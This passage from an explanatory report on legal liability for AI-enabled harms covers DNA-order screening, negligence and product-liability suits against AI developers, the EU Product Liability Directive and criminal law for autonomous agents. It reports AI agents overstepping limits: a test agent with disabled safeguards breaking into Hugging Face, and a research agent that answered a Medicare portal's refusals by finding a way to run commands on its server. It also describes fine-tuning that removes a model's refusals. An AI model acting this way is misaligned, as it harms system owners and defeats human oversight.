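
Bills in both houses of Congress would close this gap. The Senate version would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Neither bill had become law by late November 2026, and both lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Foreign suppliers are largely outside American control, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins,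 2026) argues that many would adopt American rules to keep selling in the US.

Complete records of DNA orders would still miss some attacks. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, notes that people can modify DNA without ordering it from a synthesis company. The 2001 anthrax attacker used a natural strain, so a search of DNA orders would probably have found nothing.

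### Showing that a model contributed

An order record can show that a suspect bought DNA, but investigators need the conversation to show that a chatbot helped him decide how to use it. The eight-year record-keeping rule for DNA suppliers has no general equivalent for American AI companies. Police can require communications providers to preserve existing records for 90 days, with one extension, while they seek a court order. This power probably covers chatbot conversations, but only those the host still has.

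If police recover the conversation and can prove that the suspect wrote the questions, it may be good evidence of his intent, even if the model refused to answer. To show that the model contributed, they also have to show that he used its answers. A laboratory notebook might record a change of method the day after the model suggested it. A mistake that appears in both the model's answers and the suspect's work would be even stronger evidence, because he would be less likely to arrive at it independently.

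Experts would also have to check whether the model's advice was correct. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND reviewed transcripts from the randomised laboratory trial of novices and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Even a long and alarming conversation with a model may therefore have hindered an attacker.

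The hardest thing to establish is what the suspect would have achieved without the model. An invented example shows why this depends on the person. Let $p_0$ be the chance of success without a model and $p_1$ the chance with one. If the model never causes an attempt to fail, the share of successful attempts that would otherwise have failed is:

$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%, two thirds of the novices who succeed with it would have failed without it. If it raises a trained biologist's chance from 30% to 33%, the gain in percentage points is larger, but only one in eleven of the biologists who succeed with it would have failed without it. Both shares are higher if the model also ruins some attempts that would otherwise have worked.

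Nobody has reliable values of $p_0$ and $p_1$ for a real attack. Uplift studies measure the average effect on volunteers doing harmless tasks, and a suspect may be better trained or more persistent, or may have used a newer model. Investigators would learn more from the suspect's own history. Months of failure followed by success soon after a correct answer from the model would be persuasive, particularly if his searches showed that he had looked for the same information elsewhere and not found it.

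The result also depends on whether "without the model" means without one company's chatbot or without any AI. A suspect who could not have used that chatbot might still have succeeded with a competitor's or an open-weight model, but failed without any AI. A government deciding whether AI has made such attacks easier should consider what would have happened without any of these models. A civil court deciding whether one developer caused the harm may need to consider what would have happened if only that developer's model had been unavailable.

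This dispute arose quickly in a case involving explosives. After a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, police released questions he had asked ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI replied that the answers had contained information already available on the internet and warnings against illegal activity. The logs showed that he had used the model, but not whether he would have managed without it.

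## Suing a developer or deployer over a crime committed with its model

The victim of a crime can sue the criminal, but the criminal is often unknown, abroad or unable to pay. The companies behind the model are easier to find and have more money. In the United States, victims mostly sue them for negligence (carelessness) or product liability (supplying something defective). *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article by the free-speech group FIRE, cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Some of these concern harm to users, including suicides. No American court appears to have held a developer liable at trial for a user's crime against someone else.

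### A negligence claim, step by step

To win, a claimant has to prove duty, breach, factual cause, legal cause and damage. After the hypothetical attack on the medical-supplies distributor, the distributor could sue the developer, the deployer whose access key the attacker stole, and the attacker himself, as operator. The attacker would have little to argue except that someone else did it. An operator would have a stronger defence in the other version, where a laboratory's agent attacked the distributor during a test.

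#### Duty

People generally have to avoid creating unreasonable risks for others, but American law seldom requires them to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. The main exception applies when they have a special relationship with the victim or the criminal. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person.

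The developer would argue that it had never heard of the distributor and at most failed to stop a criminal. The distributor would answer that the developer helped create the danger because its model carried out the break-in. Much depends on which description the judge accepts, because the rule about strangers covers only failures to protect. The deployer would argue that it was also a victim and that its own product played no part. The laboratory would find it hard to deny a duty, because it chose to start the agent.

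#### Breach

In 1947 Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of a precaution, $B$, with the probability of the harm, $P$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose better monitoring would cost a developer $2 million a year and lower the yearly chance of a $500 million loss from 3% to 2%. The expected saving is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million a year, so a developer that skipped the monitoring would be careless. Nobody has reliable probabilities for AI-enabled attacks, so both sides would call experts to testify about what a sensible company does.

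The developer would cite its refusal training and account monitoring, and say that the attacker had disguised his work as authorised testing. The deployer would have to explain how it stored the key and why it took days to notice the bill. The laboratory would defend how it isolated the agent, which would be difficult if it had switched off safeguards without watching the agent more closely.

#### Factual cause

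The distributor must show that it would probably have avoided the loss if the defendant had taken proper care. The earlier calculation for biological attacks also applies here, with $p_0$ now as the attacker's chance of success had the developer taken that care. Proper care would have prevented more than half of the successful attacks only if $p_1 > 2p_0$. A distributor with only statistical evidence must therefore show that the carelessness more than doubled the attacker's chance of success.

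The developer would argue that if its model had refused, the attacker would have tried another one. Suppose the novice in that calculation had a 3% chance of success with the developer's model and would have had a 2% chance with the best open-weight alternative. The developer's failure to refuse then accounts for only one third of the successes, and the claim fails. This defence gets stronger as open-weight models catch up with hosted ones. Evidence about the particular attacker can outweigh such averages, for instance if he had already tried other models without success.

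The deployer would argue that the attacker would otherwise have stolen someone else's key. The laboratory cannot make that argument, because the attack would not have happened without its test.

#### Legal cause

Courts also limit liability for harm that care would have prevented. They often treat a third party's deliberate crime as a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the legal link between the defendant's fault and the harm. The criminal chose freely to do harm, and without such a limit a business might have to pay for any crime that its goods made easier. Two federal appeals courts rejected claims against companies that made fertiliser of the kind used in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The claimants had argued that the companies could have made the fertiliser harder to detonate.

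A crime does not break the causal link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm when the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A hotel that ignores a broken lock after several burglaries can't escape liability by blaming the next burglar. In 2003 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims against airlines and Boeing over the attacks of 11 September 2001, because passenger screening and cockpit doors exist partly to stop hijackers.

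AI developers resemble both groups in part. Their models have many lawful uses, as fertiliser does. But developers also test models for hacking and weapons-related abilities, train them to refuse harmful requests, and ban suspicious accounts, so they can't easily call these crimes unforeseeable. A hosted model seems closer to the airline case, since the company can still intervene while the crime is under way. The developer's best reply is that expecting some users to be criminals is different from having reason to suspect the particular user who committed the crime.

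The deployer can point to two separate crimes, the theft of its key and the attack. The laboratory has no criminal to blame, so it would have to argue that nobody could have foreseen its agent's behaviour, which is harder to believe since the Hugging Face break-in.

If more than one party is liable, a jury can divide the fault. In 2005 a jury assigned 68% of the fault for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing to the Port Authority, which owned the complex, and 32% to the bombers. New York's highest court later ruled that the authority was immune. In California a negligent defendant may have to pay all of a victim's economic losses but only its own share of the award for pain and suffering. A developer 10% at fault for injuries that led to $1 million in medical bills and a $2 million award for pain and suffering could therefore owe $1.2 million if nobody else can pay.

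*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) offers a simpler, non-legal theory in which responsibility falls on whoever chooses to act on what they receive, and ultimately on the agent's owner. Most developers would not be responsible under that theory. Under negligence law, however, a developer that carelessly supplied a dangerous model can share liability with the owner who used it.

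#### Damage

Cyberattack victims have particular difficulty suing under negligence law, which readily compensates injury and property damage but usually not purely financial loss. Courts limit claims for financial loss because one accident can reduce trade at thousands of businesses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents from the neighbourhood. The distributor's losses are mostly of this kind, such as cancelled orders, investigators' fees and the cost of notifying customers. If the agent had wiped the distributor's records, the distributor could claim property damage, but American courts disagree about whether lost data qualifies.

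One exception is *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), in which Pennsylvania's supreme court let employees of a medical centre sue it after hackers stole their personal data, because it had collected the data and had to protect it. The ruling helps people sue a company that held their data, but it helps the distributor much less, because the distributor had no dealings with the developer.

Having dealings with the developer can also be a disadvantage, because the victim may have accepted terms of use that require private arbitration. A victim who never opened an account has not accepted such terms. The law firm Alston & Bird describes *Woodard v. OpenAI*, in which consumers and businesses sued over a cyberattack on Mixpanel, a company that collected data about OpenAI's users. OpenAI replied that its terms of use required the plaintiffs to use private arbitration.

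### Proving what the company foresaw

Developers publish a good deal of evidence that claimants can use. A safety framework describes which dangerous abilities a company tests for and how it will respond if it finds them. A system card reports the results for a given model. After Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 without safeguards and OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra, neither company could plausibly tell a jury that it had not considered the danger.

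A framework can also help show what reasonable care looks like. If a company promised a safeguard in its framework and then left it out, the claimant can cite the promise. Breaking an internal rule does not usually prove negligence by itself, though, because judges are wary of punishing companies for setting themselves higher standards than the law requires. The same documents can help the defence, for example if they record careful tests before release that found no serious risk.

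Usage logs can be stronger evidence because they can show what the company knew about a particular user. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes a complaint that a stalking victim filed in California in April 2026. She says OpenAI's automated system flagged her former boyfriend's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and deactivated it, and that an employee restored it the next day. She reported him to OpenAI in November. According to her complaint, OpenAI called the report "extremely serious and troubling" but did nothing before police arrested him in January 2026. If she can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it didn't know about either of them.

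Such cases could tempt companies to monitor less or delete logs sooner. Negligence law partly removes this temptation, because a company can be liable for ignoring a risk it should have known about, even if it didn't know. But it is much harder for a plaintiff to prove what a company would have seen if it had looked than to produce a warning the company itself generated.

### Whether a model is a product

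In a product liability claim, the victim can often win by proving a defect, without proving carelessness. The defect may be in the design or in missing warnings. However, product liability law has traditionally covered goods but not services or ideas.

The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought after her 14-year-old son used a chatbot and killed himself. In 2025 a Florida federal judge, deciding only whether the case could proceed, treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design. Her examples of design included missing age checks and the lack of a way to report problems, according to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*. Commentators disagree about whether she found the chatbot to be a product. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says she did, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI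 Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says she left the question open. The parties settled, so no court reviewed her reasoning.

The distinction between design and content will matter to crime victims. Letting a banned user straight back in looks like a design fault, while a correct answer to a dangerous question looks more like content, which the First Amendment may protect. FIRE cites *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which an appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for a mushroom guide that misidentified poisonous species. FIRE fears that developers facing broad liability would stop their models answering useful practical questions.

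The protection has limits. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let murder victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals, a concession no mainstream developer would make. An agent that runs commands on a victim's server is also doing something different from publishing a book, and FIRE accepts that free-speech law may treat agents differently.

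Social media cases have lately favoured claimants who challenge a platform's design. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) reports that in June a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube because Instagram's design had harmed the claimant regardless of its content. Meta expects to win on appeal. Treating a model as a product would still not help most cyber victims, since product liability also limits recovery for financial loss. Mondaq's earlier article notes that a federal court in New York dismissed gamblers' claims against DraftKings, a betting company, because they had no physical injury.

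### Suits by victims of users' crimes

The largest group of cases concerns the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged conversations about gun violence, but it had not told the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

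Families were the first to sue OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, in April. WVIA's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that thirty more complaints followed on 2 September. The claimants say that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that its public relations side overruled them. OpenAI denies that its head of global affairs took part in the decision or that public relations influenced it. British Columbia has also sued and wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

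By November a federal judge in California had 41 of these suits. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) describes OpenAI's request to dismiss them. The company argues that the First Amendment protects the conversations, that ChatGPT is a service, and that neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist with a duty to protect others. It also cites the logs in its defence, saying that daily messages fell from about 30 to about three in the months before the shooting and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

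Those figures weaken the argument that OpenAI could have predicted this attack, but not the allegation that it already had enough information to call the police in June 2025. The claimants would still have to show that the police would have acted and prevented the shooting eight months later, which may be the hardest part of their case. They generally can't rely on OpenAI's later promise to report credible threats, because federal evidence rules bar using subsequent improvements to prove earlier negligence.

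OpenAI also wants the cases heard in British Columbia. The judge was due to consider that request on 17 December, along with a newspaper publisher's request to unseal court records. Moving the cases could considerably reduce any award to the families, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering.

Suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University depend more on what ChatGPT told the attacker. One victim's family alleges that the chatbot helped with planning and encouraged the gunman's delusions (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*). OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available in public sources. OpenAI can use this defence to argue that the information was protected speech, that giving it was not careless, and that the gunman could have found it elsewhere. The defence doesn't address the alleged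 encouragement, which OpenAI denies. In late November, the company asked a federal court to dismiss the amended suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Two suits in California arise from the death of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing in state court and his in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside hers. The judge found only that the suits were different enough for both to proceed, and did not address whether OpenAI was at fault. A newer suit, reported in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a plan to murder her husband.

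None of these cases concerns hacking or a CBRN weapon. The suits over agents that broke into computer systems don't come from the direct victims. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in September over the attack on Hugging Face, which is not a party to the suit. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law and of failing to supervise agents whose safeguards it had disabled. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

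In November four other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX over similar incidents (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can order a company to change its conduct but not to pay damages, and claimants must have lost money or property themselves. LASST says it spent staff time and resources dealing with the incident. California courts sometimes count such spending by an organisation as a loss, if it was not just preparation for the lawsuit.

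### The European Union's product liability directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, a point disputed in the United States, and its preamble includes AI systems. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

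Only natural persons can claim, though they need not have bought or used the product. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes purely financial loss, property used exclusively for work, and data used for professional purposes. The distributor would therefore have no claim under the directive, but a person whose family photographs the agent destroyed might.

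A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. In the preamble's example, the third party exploits a security weakness in the product. If a criminal instead uses a working AI model against someone else, the victim would first have to persuade a court that the model was defective because it helped the criminal.

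The preamble also says that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper defective. Developers will cite this in cases about a chatbot's advice, but it applies less well to an agent's actions.

Claimants get more help with evidence. A court can order a company to disclose the evidence it has, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that whatever is presumed is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

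The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model for free is not liable, but a company that builds the model into a paid product can be liable for its defects. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a company gives a model away to attract customers to its other services. Some open-weight licences also restrict how people may use the model, so the exemption may not cover those models.

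Businesses that can't use the directive depend on each country's ordinary liability law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims under these national laws easier. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October.

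### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model trained to refuse hacking requests. A small firm fine-tunes the model (trains it further) to remove the refusals and make it better at finding weaknesses in networks. A reseller runs this version on its own servers and sells access. A criminal buys an account and uses the model to lock a hospital's records. The hospital loses $20 million, and a patient dies after staff send her ambulance elsewhere.

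In the United States, the hospital and the patient's family can both sue the criminal if he is found. The reseller is probably the best of the other targets because it ran the model, took payment, could have monitored the account and knew that the model would not refuse. Breach of duty would be the weakest part of the claim if the requests looked like authorised security testing, but an earlier complaint about the same customer would make the claim much stronger.

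The fine-tuning firm deliberately removed the model's refusals, so it would have trouble arguing that a criminal customer was unforeseeable. It would argue instead that the criminal could have used any of several similar models, which makes factual cause the weakest part of the plaintiff's case. The firm may also have no money to pay damages.

The claim against the original developer is weakest on legal cause. Two independent businesses and a criminal acted after the release, and the developer could neither monitor the account nor withdraw the model. The claimants would have to argue that releasing the weights was itself careless because the developer knew that others could cheaply remove the refusals. A court would have to weigh that danger against the value of open models to researchers and small companies, and many judges would rather leave that decision to legislators. A licence that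 forbids criminal use shows that the developer took some care, but it wouldn't have stopped anyone.

The hospital also has to overcome the bar on recovering purely financial loss, unless it can show that locking the records damaged its property. The family doesn't have this problem, but must prove that the patient would probably have lived if she had arrived sooner. German prosecutors investigated a similar death after a ransomware attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital in 2020 and concluded that the delay had not caused it. The family could also sue the hospital for poor security or for having no working backup, and the hospital would blame the criminal, as the AI companies do.

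The hospital has no claim under the EU directive because it is not a natural person. The family could sue the fine-tuning firm, since a business that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. The reseller also counts as a manufacturer if it sells the model under its own brand. Otherwise it is a distributor, and is liable only if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

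The family's case against both the firm and the original developer is weakest on whether the model was defective. The firm would say that its customers wanted a model without refusals for legitimate security work and that the model performed as advertised. The family would answer that the test is what the public may expect, and that patients are entitled to expect some protection from a tool built to break into networks. The original developer has a better defence, even if it acted commercially, because it can show that the refusals were still in place when the model left its control. The family would have to argue that the model was already defective then because anyone could strip the refusals out.

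## Criminal law when an agent acts without instructions

Carelessness can make a company liable for damages, but it is rarely enough to convict anyone of hacking. Computer crime laws generally require that a person meant to get into a system without permission. Otherwise, people could commit a crime by clicking a bad link. It is therefore hard to convict anyone when an agent breaks into a system while carrying out an innocent task.

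### What American law requires

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its broadest offence applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986 to protect people who accessed someone else's files by mistake.

Recklessness means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The CFAA punishes a person who recklessly damages a computer, but only if they intentionally broke into it first. A laboratory that ran a test knowing its agents might escape and break into a computer would be reckless about the break-in rather than intending it, so this offence wouldn't apply.

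The nearest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that copied itself from computer to computer much faster than he expected and crashed many of them. He argued that he hadn't intended any damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, and the law at the time required no other intent. Unlike Morris, a developer that asks an agent to look up public statistics doesn't intend to enter other people's computers without authorisation.

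The Hugging Face attack falls somewhere in between. OpenAI told its agents to exploit software flaws, but it meant them to do so on test systems it was entitled to attack. A prosecutor would need evidence that somebody at OpenAI wanted the agents to go beyond those systems, or learned that they were inside another company's systems and deliberately let them continue.

American companies are criminally liable for crimes that employees commit at work and at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors can't use this rule if no employee committed a crime. Courts have sometimes added together what several employees knew, but their combined knowledge doesn't amount to an intention to break into a computer system. An AI agent can't supply that intention because the law doesn't recognise it as a person with a state of mind.

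### The Medicare portal incident

The OpenAI agent's intrusion into a Medicare statistics service has forced Australia to consider the same problem. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November 2026.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked some of the safeguards that public models have. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. This portal publishes aggregate figures about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. (It was still 18 June in San Francisco, which explains why many reports give that date. An Associated Press report in KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department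 website prompts rebuke* (2026) puts the access on 18 July, which doesn't fit the documents.)

After the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials.

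OpenAI recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity that followed the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

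On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, and had learned that it should send even partial information. He agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that OpenAI promised more monitoring during training and a review of agent tests going back to November 2025.

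The apology was mainly about the delay. That matters politically, but a company's slowness in September can't prove what its staff intended in June.

### Why no prosecution followed

Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the incident "definitely does raise questions about whether the law has been broken", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government asked a task force to look into it. But government sources considered a breach of Australian law unlikely, according to a report by Australia's ABC relayed by the Russian news site The Insider.

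The most relevant offence is in section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code. A prosecutor must prove that a person caused unauthorised access to restricted data or an unauthorised change to it, intended to cause that access or change, and knew that it was unauthorised. Causation may be easy to prove, since the Code requires only that the person's conduct substantially contributed to the access, and OpenAI started the agent. Intention and knowledge are much harder to prove. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, calls AI agents "a poor fit" for such offences because a prosecutor must prove the state of mind of the people or company behind the agent.

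Australian law gives prosecutors an option that American law lacks. Under the Criminal Code, a company can have the necessary intention or knowledge if it authorised or permitted the offence, and one way to prove this is to show that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated lawbreaking. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI tolerated agents that ignored refusals. The argument would depend on what the company knew before 19 June, so the warning that its staff dismissed on 27 June, eight days later, would not support it. Prosecutors would also struggle to treat the AI agent's act as the company's own, because the Code attributes to a company the acts of its employees, agents and officers, and "agent" there means someone who acts for the company in law.

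Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news digest compiled partly by AI, reports that the Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The digest also says the agent broke no current law, but the police's reason for not investigating doesn't support that conclusion. The victim was a government agency, so the government could presumably have reported the crime. When a journalist asked Albanese on 10 November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he gave no direct answer.

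Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thinks Australia should prosecute. "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking," he told TimesLIVE in *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). He is right that a human researcher who got around the portal's refusals would risk a conviction, but that researcher would have known what he was doing. When an agent does the same thing without instructions, no one has a guilty mind, even though the victim is in the same position.

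### The proposed "failure to prevent" offence

On 10 November the Australian government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its own agencies and accepted all of them, but withheld the full report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government consider two changes to criminal law, neither of which it has yet agreed to make. The first is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", which would back up the safety standards that Australia plans to legislate in 2027. The second is a separate offence for a company that develops a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

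The idea comes from laws on other corporate crimes. Under section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone who performs services for it, such as an employee or a sales agent, pays a bribe to win it business. Prosecutors don't have to show that any director knew about the bribe. The company can defend itself by proving that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery, and otherwise faces an unlimited fine. Britain later created similar offences for tax evasion and fraud, and Australia has had one for foreign bribery since 2024.

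A British case from 2018 shows how demanding the defence can be. Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, discovered bribes, reported them to the police and argued that a business its size needed only simple controls. The jury convicted it anyway. By then the company had no assets, so the judge imposed no punishment.

The British model doesn't fit AI agents exactly, because section 7 still requires a bribe, which means a person must have acted with a corrupt intention. If Australia required the agent to have committed a crime, the new offence would fail for the same reason as the old one. The review's phrase "harmful conduct" avoids this problem but is much vaguer. Albanese described the direct implications of the Medicare breach as minor, so the offence might not cover the incident that prompted it.

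The recommendation also does not settle who bears the burden of proof. British companies must prove that their procedures were adequate, but the review's wording could require prosecutors to prove that the developer's steps were unreasonable. That would be difficult when the developer has most of the evidence.

It is also unclear whether the offence would cover misuse. The wording refers to the company that developed the model, and could be read to include cases where a criminal directs the model or somebody else has altered an open-weight model. A developer can do much less about those cases than about its own tests, so Parliament would do better to treat them separately.

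### What would count as reasonable steps

Under British guidance on bribery, companies should assess their risks, match their procedures to those risks, check the people they work with, train staff, involve senior managers and keep reviewing the results. A developer could take similar steps before giving an agent internet access. It could test how the agent behaves when a website refuses a request, then decide which sites the agent may visit and what it may send to them, and name an employee with the authority to stop the run.

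Walsh says OpenAI could have disconnected the computer from the internet. That would have worked, but the agent's task was to do research online. OpenAI might instead have used saved copies of websites, or blocked every kind of request that an ordinary visitor wouldn't make. An agent with fewer safeguards than a public model also needs closer supervision. Monitoring software could have paused the run when the agent was refused access and began looking for another way in.

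A reasonable standard should depend on the company's size and on what developers knew at the time. OpenAI said in October that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on reviewing past activity, according to Information Age. A small firm could not afford that, though it would probably have far fewer agents to watch. OpenAI could plausibly claim in June that it had not expected a research agent to hack a government server, but no large developer could easily make that claim after the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents.

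### Objections to the offence

Some critics doubt that the offence would work. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the threat of prosecution has not prevented much in cybersecurity so far. This is true of criminals who hide their identities or work from countries that protect them. Developers are easier to deter because they have known addresses and a lot to lose. Laura Ellis of Arctic Wolf, another security company, argues that stopping agents from going rogue is as much an engineering problem as a legal one. She accepts, though, that legal accountability can encourage companies to invest in testing and safeguards.

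Companies in other dangerous industries can already be convicted of crimes when nobody meant any harm. Australian employers, for example, can commit a crime by failing to take reasonably practicable steps to protect workers, even if nobody gets hurt. Convicting a company without intent may still seem unfair, especially if the rules are unclear. Edison notes in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* that the government has not said how much knowledge or negligence prosecutors would have to prove under the planned law. Clear guidance before it takes effect would deal with much of this problem.

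The more serious danger is that the offence, like civil suits, would tempt companies to stop looking for incidents or keep quiet about them. Australia learned about the Medicare breach only because OpenAI searched its own records and sent an email. According to Head Topics, companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, and the government also plans to make reporting compulsory. The protection would have to be generous enough to encourage reporting, but a company that ignored repeated warnings shouldn't escape punishment by promptly reporting the disaster that followed.

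Enforcement could also cause diplomatic trouble. TimesLIVE reports that Australia's technology laws have already angered the Trump administration, and most of the likely defendants are American. Australia could probably fine a company that does business there, but it would struggle to get evidence from the company's American offices without US help.

### Italy's decree

Italy already has criminal penalties for some AI safety failures, although Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes the Australian proposal as a world first. The Italian decree came into force on 30 September 2026. According to Mondaq, it applies when a company endangers life or safety by failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight for a high-risk AI system. It also covers unlawful alterations that create a similar danger, and professional users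 who intentionally leave out human oversight. Penalties are higher if the failure endangers state security.

Italian prosecutors can therefore bring charges before anyone is hurt. They also have a list of required safeguards to check, which makes the offence clearer than a general duty to take reasonable steps. But the offence is narrower, because an agent that copied statistics from a health portal would probably not endanger anyone's life, and a general research agent might not count as a high-risk system. The Australian offence could cover both cases, depending on how Parliament defines harm.

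### Enforcement in the United States

The US has no comparable federal offence, so authorities would have to use older laws. A Reuters explainer carried by CNA in September says the Justice Department could use fraud, securities and computer crime statutes and argue that a company knowingly or recklessly allowed an agent's misconduct. This argument would work best under statutes that require only recklessness, but the CFAA would still require intent for a simple break-in.

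The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone intended to deceive. If a developer falsely promised that its test agents could not reach the internet, the FTC might have a case. But it can't bring criminal charges, and it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this law. It can obtain an order requiring better safeguards and seek penalties if the company breaks the order. The FTC would have a weaker case against a developer that made no promises, particularly if the victim was a foreign government and no consumers lost anything.

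On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Task Force. According to the National Law Review, the memorandum behind it directs the task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases, recommend enforcement priorities, and develop guidance on prosecutions and on companies' compliance measures. The memorandum creates no new crime. It emphasises misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, so an accident during a laboratory test may not be a priority.

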